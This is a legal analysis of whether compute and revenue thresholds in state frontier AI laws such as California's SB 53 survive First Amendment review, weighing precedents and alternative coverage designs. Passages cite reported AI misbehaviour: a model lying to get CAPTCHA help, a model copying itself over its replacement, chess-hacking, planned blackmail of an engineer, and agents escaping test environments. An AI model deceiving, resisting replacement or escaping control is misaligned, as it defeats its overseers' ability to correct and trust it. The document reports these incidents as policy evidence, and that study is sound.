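The main precedent concerns a tax on ink. Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax, but in 1971 it began to tax the paper and ink that went into them. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth of these materials that each publication used in a year. At a tax rate of 4%, that was a credit of $4,000, enough to relieve nearly every newspaper in the state. The effect in the first two years was as follows:

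| | 1974 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid-circulation newspapers in Minnesota | 388 | 374 |
| Newspapers whose publishers owed the tax | 14 | 16 |
| Publishers that owed the tax | 11 | 13 |
| Tax paid by the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company | $608,634 | $636,113 |

The company's payment in 1974 was about two-thirds of the $893,355 that the state collected. It sued for a refund.

In Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held the tax unconstitutional. Justice O'Connor reasoned that Minnesota had created a special tax for the press and, through the exemption, had placed it on only a few publishers. Singling out the press, or a few publishers within it, gives officials a way to threaten their critics. A state can raise a tax on 11 publishers with little political risk, because other businesses don't pay it and have little reason to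 object. She therefore required the state to show an interest of compelling importance that it could not achieve without treating the press differently.

O'Connor found no evidence that Minnesota had meant to censor anyone, and did not think the company needed such evidence to win. The absence of such evidence distinguishes the case from Grosjean v. American Press Co. (1936), in which the Court struck down a Louisiana tax on newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. Only 13 of at least 124 publishers owed that tax, and nearly all the large papers subject to it had opposed Senator Huey Long, who described it as a tax on lying.

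Minnesota defended its exemption by arguing that large publications imposed greater social costs and could more easily bear the tax. A supporter of SB 53 could defend its revenue line in similar terms. O'Connor doubted that the state was committed to this principle, because it had no comparable exemptions for small businesses outside the press. An exemption that left so few publishers paying the tax began to look like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers". Justice White disagreed with much of her opinion but joined this part, and thought the exemption was enough by itself to invalidate the tax.

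The tax was light, but that did not help Minnesota either. Justice Rehnquist calculated in dissent that an ordinary sales tax would have cost the company about $3.7 million over the two years, three times what it paid. The majority replied that courts are bad at comparing such burdens and that special treatment is a threat even when it is mild. A state that defends its frontier AI law only on the ground that the duties are light would be making Rehnquist's argument, which the majority rejected.

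Frontier AI laws resemble Minnesota's tax in that they cover only a handful of companies, and the heavier duties may fall on fewer still. The closest parallel is that New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers a share of the state's costs. O'Connor's opinion suggests a defence for those charges. She distinguished licence taxes on religious literature partly because they were unrelated to the cost of administering a valid regulatory scheme. A charge limited to the state's actual costs is therefore safer than one that raises money for other purposes.

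Later cases narrowed the rule. In Leathers v. Medlock (1991), the Supreme Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax fell on about 100 cable operators with varied programming and did not threaten any particular ideas. In the first Turner decision (1994), the Court explained that treating speakers differently does not require strict scrutiny if some special characteristic of the regulated speakers justifies it, a rule it repeated in TikTok. But it also noted in Turner that the must-carry rules, though easier on small cable systems, applied to almost all systems rather than a select few. A frontier AI law applies to a select few developers, so a state would have to show that some special characteristic of those developers justifies the different treatment.

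### User and revenue lines in social media laws

Social media laws often exempt smaller companies, and lawsuits over these laws show when such exemptions make judges suspicious. Florida's 2021 law restricted content moderation by platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users. A federal district judge blocked it that year, applying strict scrutiny partly because the law treated otherwise identical speakers differently based on their size. Texas set its threshold at 50 million monthly users in the United States. A district judge there found that this threshold excluded Parler and Gab, two smaller networks popular with conservatives, and that legislators had meant to target the large platforms they considered biased.

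The Fifth Circuit reversed the Texas ruling in *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022). Judge Oldham's opinion upheld the restrictions on large platforms, partly because Texas could reasonably regard the largest platforms' market power as a special characteristic. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated both that decision and the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on Florida's law because the lower courts had not properly analysed the facial challenges. The Court did not decide whether the size thresholds were valid.

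Florida's case is still undecided. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida sent it to trial in its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge wrote that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was aimed at the platforms' supposed liberal bias, but he did not rule on the size threshold.

Other courts have not addressed the issue either. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on content moderation reports. That law exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, which makes it the closest model for SB 53's threshold. The court objected to what the reports had to contain, not to the exemption. A Texas law on children's use of social media, which took effect in September 2024, exempts small businesses. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v.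 Paxton*, Judge Douglas (2026) resolved the challenges to that law through standing, precedent and a federal statute, and did not reach the remaining constitutional questions.

No appellate decision still in force settles whether a revenue threshold of this kind singles out speakers. The trial judges who objected to size thresholds had evidence that legislators disliked the covered companies' opinions. The California record on SB 53 shows lawmakers trying to spare startups and satisfy opponents, and contains no similar evidence of hostility. Anthropic, which proposed a revenue threshold and supported the final bill, already had billions of dollars in annual revenue and so did not exempt itself.

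### What might justify different treatment of large developers

A state would most naturally justify the exemption by arguing that compliance burdens small firms more. A framework takes about the same work regardless of how many customers a developer has. If it costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.04% for one that earns $5 billion.

But a developer above the compute threshold is seldom small in the usual sense. Wiener told the committee that the companies his bill covered were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models. The same $2 million framework costs 1% of a $200 million training run, whatever the company's revenue. The argument is also weaker with the revenue line at $500 million than it was at $100 million, since a company with $450 million in revenue hardly needs protection from a $2 million expense.

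States can at least answer O'Connor's objection that Minnesota helped no small businesses except newspapers, because many regulatory laws spare smaller companies. California's consumer privacy law, for example, uses revenue of about $25 million as one of its tests for coverage. O'Connor herself cited Mabee v. White Plains Publishing Co. (1946), in which the Court upheld an exemption from federal wage law for small newspapers because it put them on a par with other small-town businesses. A challenger would answer that the AI threshold is about 20 times the privacy law's.

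The other justification is that large developers pose distinct risks. Revenue from a paid AI service roughly tracks how much people use it, and a model with 100 million users gives more potential attackers a chance to get past its safeguards. A company with a large business may also run many copies of its models internally, which increases the opportunities for one to escape control. The second risk supports the duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use.

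The reasoning fails for revenue unrelated to AI. X's advertising sales did not make Grok-3 more dangerous, yet they would have moved xAI into the upper tier. The affiliate rule makes sense as a measure of what a developer can afford and as a way to stop companies from splitting up to avoid duties, but not as a measure of risk. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic gave another reason, that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This explains why few of them exceed the compute threshold, but not why those that do should have lighter duties.

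Revenue is still not a special characteristic of the kind that foreign control was for TikTok, so a state should argue that compute is the special characteristic and that revenue only exempts some developers from a group already chosen for a reason related to danger. Minnesota could not make that argument in *Minneapolis Star*, because every newspaper used paper and ink, and only size separated those that paid the tax from those that did not. A court would probably accept the distinction and apply intermediate scrutiny to the heavier duties if it regards the compute threshold as a reasonable proxy for danger. If it does not, the revenue threshold has no safety rationale of its own, and *Minneapolis Star* becomes much harder to distinguish.

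## Other ways to draw the line, and whether a state must use them

A developer that objects to the compute and revenue thresholds will usually suggest a better way to decide which developers have duties. Whether that suggestion matters in court depends on two Supreme Court decisions that seem to conflict. In *Ward*, the Court held that a law can be narrowly tailored even if a less restrictive alternative would adequately serve the government's interest. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), it required the government to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail to serve that interest.

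### The painted lines in Massachusetts

In 2000, Massachusetts created an 18-foot zone around the entrances of abortion clinics. Inside it, nobody could come within six feet of another person to offer a leaflet or counselling unless that person consented. The police found consent hard to judge in a crowd, so in 2007 the legislature replaced the rule with a 35-foot zone, which clinics marked with painted arcs. Most people could not enter this zone during business hours.

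Eleanor McCullen stood outside a Planned Parenthood clinic in Boston and tried, in quiet conversation, to persuade women not to have abortions. The new zone kept her off a 56-foot stretch of sidewalk. Jean Zarrella, who did the same work there, estimated having about 100 successful conversations before the zone took effect and none since.

Every justice voted against the zones, and Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority. He found the law content neutral but held that it failed Ward's test. Massachusetts already had a law against obstructing clinic entrances, but it could not point to a single prosecution under such laws in at least 17 years, and its most recent injunctions dated from the 1990s. Other places ordered crowds to disperse when they blocked a door, and New York City made it a crime to follow and harass someone within 15 feet of a clinic. The evidence of crowding came mainly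 from one clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the zones surrounded every clinic in the state.

A police captain had told legislators that a fixed zone would "make our job so much easier". Roberts agreed, but held that the government must show that the alternatives would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". A challenger will quote that line against the compute threshold, because lawmakers chose compute largely because it is easier to measure than danger.

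### Reconciling McCullen with Ward

In Ward, Justice Kennedy wrote that a court may not strike down a law merely because a less restrictive one was available, "so long as the means chosen are not substantially broader than necessary". Massachusetts did not meet that condition, because its zones excluded many people who had never obstructed anyone. The alternatives showed that the state could have avoided excluding them.

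Two decisions from 2025 support this reading. The Supreme Court rejected TikTok's proposed alternatives and distinguished McCullen as a case in which the state had not considered less restrictive measures that other jurisdictions had used successfully. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the websites proposed that Texas encourage parents to install filtering software, or have internet providers block adult material unless a household asked for it. The Supreme Court (2025) upheld Texas's age checks "even assuming these approaches are equally or more effective", because the state's interest would be served less effectively without the checks and no substantial portion of their burden on speech failed to advance it.

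A developer therefore has to show first that a large part of the law's burden falls on harmless models. If it does, the state must explain why it passed over available alternatives that would have spared them. If it can't, even an excellent alternative is probably irrelevant. McCullen and Paxton remain in some tension, because Chief Justice Roberts put the burden of proof on the government in McCullen, and Justice Thomas dismissed the alternatives in Paxton without mentioning that case. A trial judge could emphasise either opinion.

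The facts of McCullen were also unusually bad for the state. The zones restricted leafleting and personal conversation on public sidewalks, and Roberts placed both among the most protected forms of expression. No other state had a similar law. By contrast, three states now use the same compute threshold, and the duties it triggers do not bar a developer from speaking in any place.

Roberts also distinguished Burson v. Freeman (1992), in which the Court upheld 100-foot zones around polling places under a stricter test than Ward's. He explained that voter intimidation and election fraud are hard to detect, whereas obstruction at a clinic is "anything but subtle". Dangerous abilities in an AI model are also hard to detect, so a state has a better reason than Massachusetts had to act before anyone has done wrong.

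### How developers can avoid a compute threshold

Any alternative must be weighed against the advantages of compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Regulators can also anticipate large training runs by tracking the resources they require, and can roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs, as Caputo (2025) explains, although these predictions are becoming less reliable as training methods change.

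Counting the operations is difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include compute that a developer uses to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a run that crashed, or try a technique that didn't work. The three state statutes leave these questions open. A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that keep it below, and officials in different states could disagree about whether the same model crosses it.

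A developer can also get more ability from less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques as they applied to the 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act. The state laws deal with some of them better than others:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Measurable gains once it reaches about 14% of the original compute | Counts in full |
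| Reusing an older model to train a new one, as in distillation | Cuts training compute by up to 10 times | The older model's compute probably does not count |
| Adding parameters to a trained model and training it further | Saves 20% to 76% of training compute | Both stages count, but the developer keeps the saving |
| Using more compute for each answer | Replaces about 100 times as much training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer | Does not count |

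Most of the remedies that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend would extend the law. For example, if a state counted a reused model's compute at ten times the actual amount, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 2 × 10^26 and become a frontier model. Such remedies don't help a challenger under McCullen because they burden more speech.

Their proposal on fine-tuning, by contrast, would narrow the state laws by counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The customer-service model in the earlier example exceeded the threshold only because of 1.2 × 10^25 operations of later training. That training was only 13% of the original run, so the model would stay below the threshold under this proposal. The change would probably exempt few models, but it would reduce safety only slightly.

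### Comparing the alternatives

The experts Governor Newsom convened after his 2024 veto published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. It sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as compute), the model itself (such as its test results) or its impact (such as its number of users). It compares them by how early anyone can determine the figure, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it.

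In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI (2025) recommended four more criteria: how closely a threshold tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is to developers and how well it adapts over time. They considered compute an excellent initial filter but wanted states to combine it with other tools. Test results, for instance, track risk more closely than compute does but are harder to define and measure.

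The table compares six alternatives with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Alternative | Burdens less speech? | Serves the goal as well? | Likely way to evade it | Discretion for officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capabilities, with no compute threshold | No, if every model needs a test | Better, if the tests are reliable | Avoid testing, or test badly | Moderate, in choosing tests |
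| Compute threshold the developer can rebut | Yes | Nearly as well | Submit selective evidence | Moderate, in judging evidence |
| Lower threshold for biological models | No | Better for biological risks | Dilute the biological data | Low |
| Designation by an agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on its expertise and speed | Release a model before the agency acts | High |
| Company's research spending | About the same | About the same | Spread spending among companies | Low |
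| Liability for misuse alone | Yes, much less | No | Lack the money to pay damages | Low for agencies, higher for courts |

### Tested capabilities

A capability trigger imposes duties on a developer when its model shows a dangerous ability in a test, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. It is the most direct answer to the complaint that compute is a poor proxy.

California considered a similar approach in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill dropped that language. The draft's threshold would have adjusted automatically as training became more efficient, but a developer would have had to predict its model's performance to know whether the law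 applied.

Nobody knows whether a model has a dangerous ability until someone tests it, so a capability trigger needs a separate rule about who must test. Requiring every developer to test would burden the harmless developers the law was supposed to spare, but if testing is voluntary, a developer can stay outside the law by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers would discourage developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find, at a time when the public depends on developers for that information. They add that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure.

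The earlier example of 30 models above the compute threshold and 300 below it, with 10 dangerous models in each group, shows how a compute threshold helps. Suppose a test costs $0.5 million per model, and the remaining duties cost $1.5 million. If the tests are perfect, the results are:

| Design | Models tested | Models with the remaining duties | Total cost | Dangerous models with the remaining duties |
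|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 30 | 30 | $60 million | 10 |
| Capability trigger for every model | 330 | 20 | $195 million | 20 |
| Compute threshold, then a capability test | 30 | 10 | $30 million | 10 |

A universal capability trigger covers every dangerous model but costs more than three times as much as the compute threshold, so a challenger can't easily present it as the less restrictive choice. The combined design, which follows the advice of Weil and colleagues, halves the cost and covers the same dangerous models as compute alone. But if the tests missed two of the ten dangerous models, those two would be exempt from the remaining duties. A state could reasonably refuse that risk when a single failure might kill more than 50 people.

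Existing laws contain part of the combined design. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to set thresholds for deciding whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to apply safeguards based on the results. A developer whose model tests as harmless may need few safeguards, but the law still covers it, and it must still maintain the framework and report.

A capability trigger could also lead a court to apply a stricter standard, because testing how well a model explains bomb-making means examining the content of its answers, while counting operations does not. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes a Virginia law on minors' use of social media that exempted sites devoted mainly to news, sports or entertainment. A trial court applied strict scrutiny because the exemptions depended on subject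 matter. The Sixth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to an Ohio law that covered sites likely to attract children, because officials would have to consider what the sites contained.

A state could answer that it was measuring a dangerous function and did not disfavour any topic, and the Supreme Court has allowed laws to consider content when they do so only to draw a neutral line. Still, by improving the law's fit, a legislature might lose the lenient standard that made fit easier to defend. Exemptions carry the same risk. An exemption for models that did not show a dangerous ability is probably safer than one for models "used mainly for entertainment".

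### A threshold the developer can rebut

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". A model with these capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays covered.

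The EU system as a whole does not burden less speech than the state laws, because its threshold is ten times lower and covers many more models. A challenger would want to combine the EU's right of rebuttal with the states' higher threshold.

Weil and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, in which a model could become exempt if, after months of use, it had not materially contributed to a specified risk, or if people had largely stopped using it. The developer could certify that a model qualifies, or a regulator or outside body could decide. The exemption might be temporary. A fixed formula would leave officials less room for judgment than a list of factors to weigh.

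Either version would exempt models that test well, which the state laws never do. In the earlier example of 60 covered models, the six obviously harmless ones could become exempt soon after notification, and the 39 others that proved harmless could become exempt after their tests. The burden would then fall only on the 15 dangerous models.

A developer could abuse the rebuttal process by submitting only favourable tests, so a state would want outside checks, as well as the power to revoke an exemption after a material change to the model. Rebuttal would also be of little use to a developer that owes only the basic transparency report, because assembling technical evidence of safety would probably cost more than publishing a contact address, a release date and a list of intended uses.

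### Lower thresholds for biological models

A state could copy the 2023 executive order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations, which applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The state's law could then cover a DNA model such as Evo 2, whose training took about 22 times that many operations.

The change would fit the law more closely to biological risk by covering more speakers, many of them universities and non-profit institutes. It would not lighten the burden on any developer already covered, so it would not help a challenger under McCullen. In litigation, the proposal would instead serve as evidence that the state left a known danger unregulated. The word "primarily" would also let a developer evade the rule by adding enough ordinary text to make biological data a minority of the total.

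### Designation by an agency

An agency could examine models one at a time and designate those that pose a danger. The European Commission can do this for models below its compute threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of registered users. The developer of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

An agency with enough staff could leave harmless models alone and regulate dangerous ones of any size. Otherwise it might do neither, and a model could spread before the agency finished its review. The larger constitutional problem is that an official with discretion over which companies have duties can favour friendly ones or punish critics. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". That kind of power makes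 a published threshold attractive to developers.

Rock Against Racism raised this objection to the bandshell guideline. Kennedy replied that successful challenges to official discretion had generally involved licensing schemes that let an official forbid speech altogether, and that flexible standards were acceptable in a rule about sound. A designation that led only to publication duties would resemble the guideline. In New York and Illinois, it would be closer to a licensing decision because those states require disclosure statements before deployment.

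Weil and colleagues would limit an agency's power to update definitions with a purpose clause, such as one confining coverage to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They also recommend reviews on a fixed schedule. These limits would make designation safer, but a state does not have to choose it. In *TikTok*, the statute named the company directly and had a separate procedure for designating other applications. TikTok argued that Congress should have relied on that procedure, but the justices held that the procedure did not change their analysis.

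### Coverage by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

They argue that many risks belong to the company as a whole. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and no one could detect either failure from a model's properties. The company could also report on all its systems at regular intervals, so it would no longer have to decide whether each change created a "new" model.

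A spending threshold has clear advantages over the states' revenue threshold. It would cover a laboratory that spends billions before it has any customers, and it would ignore income from unrelated businesses. A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among several legal entities, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the attempt would be easy to notice. The threshold's weakness is that it could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

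They expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold. It would still need some revision, because a company whose spending triples every year goes from $100 million to $1 billion in about two years.

The proposal does little to help a challenger, because it would cover roughly the same leading companies. Experts also disagree about it. Weil and colleagues shared the California experts' doubts about developer-level thresholds and preferred, for now, compute combined with other measures. CSIS also found that frontier AI frameworks differ on what to govern, although they largely agree on how. Under Ward, such disagreement favours the state, because judges may not settle it by choosing the policy they prefer.

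Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations subjects a company to rules about its activities generally. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. The framework duty in the state laws works similarly but adds a revenue condition.

### Liability for misuse alone

A state could drop the thresholds, punish people who use AI to commit crimes, and let victims sue developers whose carelessness contributed to the harm. This is the closest equivalent to the injunctions Roberts recommended in McCullen because they apply to particular people who have already caused a problem. A developer that caused no harm would have nothing to publish or file. Weil and colleagues argue that correctly scoped liability is compatible with innovation and well suited to uncertainty.

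Liability and criminal penalties for misuse would serve the state's goal much less well if they completely replaced frontier AI laws. Damages can't undo 50 deaths, and a start-up with $80 million in revenue could not pay for $1 billion in destruction. The threat of prison may not deter a terrorist. If a model deceives its developer or its users, the cause probably lies in its training, which a law against misuse does not reach. Liability also works better when victims and prosecutors can find out what a developer knew, and published frameworks and incident reports help provide that evidence.

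Rules that instead impose duties on users in advance could burden more speech than the compute threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media.

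### The challenger's best argument

A right to rebut the compute threshold is a developer's best argument under McCullen. It would keep the state's chosen number, still cover untested models and remove duties only from models shown to be harmless. A state that opposes it must explain why it needs to keep burdening those models. If the state answers that individual decisions take time and staff, its argument resembles the police captain's testimony in McCullen that a fixed buffer zone would make his job easier, which the Court found insufficient.

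The EU's example helps a challenger because Roberts faulted Massachusetts for ignoring methods used elsewhere. But those methods had already proved effective, and the EU's procedure has not had time to do so, since the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only in August 2026. A state could add that clean tests are unreliable, that Albertini lets it judge a rule by its general effect, and that an official who grants exemptions has some of the discretion that a fixed number avoids.

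Those answers would probably be enough while most models above the threshold are new or poorly understood. They would be much less persuasive if the developer could identify a large class of models that had passed demanding tests for several years and were still subject to the full duties. Before then, a state could weaken the developer's argument without giving up much by temporarily exempting models that pass a published list of tests. The exemption would end whenever the developer materially changed the model.

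## The evidence a state needs, and what happens as the line ages

A lawsuit over the thresholds would raise many factual questions that nobody has answered, such as how many models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous and whether published frameworks make them safer. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the party with the burden of proof loses on it. The state usually bears that burden under intermediate scrutiny, although courts lighten it by deferring to a legislature's reasonable predictions.

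### What the state must prove

In Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC (1994) (Turner I), the U.S. Supreme Court's first decision on the must-carry rules for cable systems, Justice Kennedy agreed that preserving local broadcasting was an important goal. But he thought the government also had to show that the harms it cited were "real, not merely conjectural", that the rules would relieve them "in a direct and material way", and that the rules did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

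Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion. Justice Stevens would have upheld the rules at once, but he voted with those four to send the case back for more evidence. When it returned in 1997, a majority took much the same approach.

The word "real" poses a problem for frontier AI laws because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the statutes describe. But Kennedy did not require the government to wait for the harm to occur. Courts must defer to a legislature's predictions if it drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and in 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the record supported Congress's "predictive judgment".

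The parties assembled much of that record during factfinding long after Congress voted. A state can therefore defend its threshold with test results and incidents that its legislators never saw.

### How the Ninth Circuit weighed California's evidence in 2026

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws that also have revenue thresholds. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change.

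The judges thought SB 253's requirement to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), they credited studies in which such mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The court rejected the business groups' arguments that California should have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself. The first argument is similar to the one an AI developer would make about who should have duties.

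California did worse where it had less evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court rejected the state's interest in preventing misleading speech because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. The court also applied strict scrutiny to the part of SB 253 that covers reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, and found that California had submitted no relevant evidence that the reports would reduce those emissions.

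The court also applied strict scrutiny to SB 261, because the reports called for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. A court that saw AI risk assessments the same way would expect much stronger evidence for the thresholds than Turner I requires. The ruling is preliminary and the panel split, so a larger panel or the Supreme Court may change it.

For AI safety frameworks, no state has an equivalent of the 7% figure, because nobody can measure a fall in catastrophes that have never happened. The best substitute is evidence about conduct, such as developers adding safeguards, delaying a release or disclosing a problem because of the law. SB 53's legislative record contains a little evidence about conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the reports developers publish voluntarily vary widely in detail, which can make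 some models look safer than others. Anthropic wrote to the committee that, without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic had an interest in binding its competitors, but a legislature could reasonably believe its claim.

### Whether states get the deference Congress gets

Kennedy gave two reasons for deferring to Congress in the Turner cases. Legislatures are better than courts at gathering and weighing large amounts of evidence on complicated, changing subjects, and federal judges owe respect to a coequal branch of the federal government. Only the first reason applies to a state legislature. The Supreme Court's deference to states has varied. It gave Massachusetts's judgment little weight in McCullen and Texas's a good deal in Paxton.

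In TikTok v. Garland, the Court gave additional deference on national security and foreign policy, which are federal responsibilities. A state could point out that its law also deals with biological weapons and cyberattacks. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom similarly disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. But he added that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and a challenger would quote that condition.

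A state would do better to call its goal public safety. States have always regulated dangers to life and property, so a court could give the legislature the ordinary deference that Texas received, though the state would still need substantial evidence.

### What the records contain on 10^26

The committee's September 2025 analysis explains most of SB 53's main features but gives no reason for the compute threshold. It names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the California Report as the bill's inspirations but does not explain why California kept SB 1047's figure instead of the EU's 10^25.

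It does contain evidence that AI systems can be dangerous. The table compares its main laboratory examples with the threshold. Epoch AI's dataset has no model above 10^26 operations before February 2025, so most of the examples can be placed above or below the threshold.

| Example in the committee's analysis | System | Above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours | A modified drug-design system, 2022 | No |
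| Students without specialised training got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour | Chatbots available in 2023 | Probably not |
| A model told a worker it had impaired vision, to get help with a test that blocks bots | GPT-4, 2023 | Probably not |
| A model due for replacement inserted its code where the new version was to go | A model from 2024 or earlier | Probably not |
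| Models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent | Models available by February 2025 | Probably not |
| A model planned to blackmail the engineer who was replacing it | Claude 4 | Possibly |

At most one of the six examples therefore involved a model that SB 53 covers. The first example involved a specialised system, which the definition of a foundation model would exclude whatever its size. A challenger could argue that California collected evidence about one group of models and regulated another.

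The state answers that weaker models had already shown these abilities and that stronger ones would probably show more. The committee reasoned that progress in AI comes mostly from increasing the resources used for training, so a legislature could expect the largest models to be the most capable. That is a fair inference from the evidence, but it would have supported a threshold of 10^25 just as well. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) have the same gap, since they cite hearing testimony and the California Report on advances in what models can do but don't connect those advances to any amount of compute.

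New York and Illinois adopted the same number later and can rely on California's evidence. In City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres (1986), the Supreme Court let a city that restricted the location of adult cinemas use Seattle's experience instead of doing its own study, as long as the city reasonably believed the evidence was relevant. But the evidence is no stronger in New York than it was in California. The number came from a 2023 federal order on reporting to the federal government, and the president could change it at any time.

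Courts have rejected specific numerical limits for lack of evidence. The Federal Communications Commission once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's cable and satellite subscribers. In Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC (2001), the D.C. Circuit applied Turner I and sent the limit back to the agency because it had arrived at 30% partly by assuming, without evidence, that large cable companies would collude against new channels.

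Courts expect a fuller explanation of numbers from agencies than from legislatures, and in Paxton the Supreme Court did not ask why Texas had chosen one-third. A state with a compute threshold would probably get similar latitude. Its position would be much safer if it ran the same tests for dangerous abilities on samples of models above and below 10^26 operations. If the models above the threshold showed those abilities far more often, the state would have evidence for drawing the line there.

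### Incidents above the line

Events in 2026 have strengthened the state's case that the danger is real. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. Anthropic disclosed similar conduct by its agents, as Reuters noted in a December 2026 account of a Bloomberg report.

These incidents involved two of the leading developers and resemble the loss of control that the statutes describe, though none was a catastrophe. To use them in defence of the compute threshold, a state would also have to prove that the models exceeded it. They probably did, but frontier developers rarely publish their training compute, so the state might need to obtain the figures through the lawsuit.

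A court should notice that the official incident data will overrepresent models above the threshold. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones. Suppose large and small models each cause ten incidents in a year, and developers report nine of the incidents involving large models and one of those involving small models. Models above the threshold would then account for 90% of reported incidents, although their true share was half. Members of the public can also report incidents, which may correct the figures slightly.

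California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning January 1, 2027. The summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so they probably won't reveal how much compute any particular model took.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, the California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether copyright protects any of it and whether it contains personal information. AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold, so the case cannot settle whether those thresholds are valid. But it raises the question of how much evidence about tailoring a court needs, and when.

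xAI filed the suit on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his reasoning. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He also thought that later evidence might show they had little value, or that the law was "more extensive than necessary". On the evidence he had, he could not tell, and he concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

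xAI struggled partly because it offered little evidence of its own. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry.

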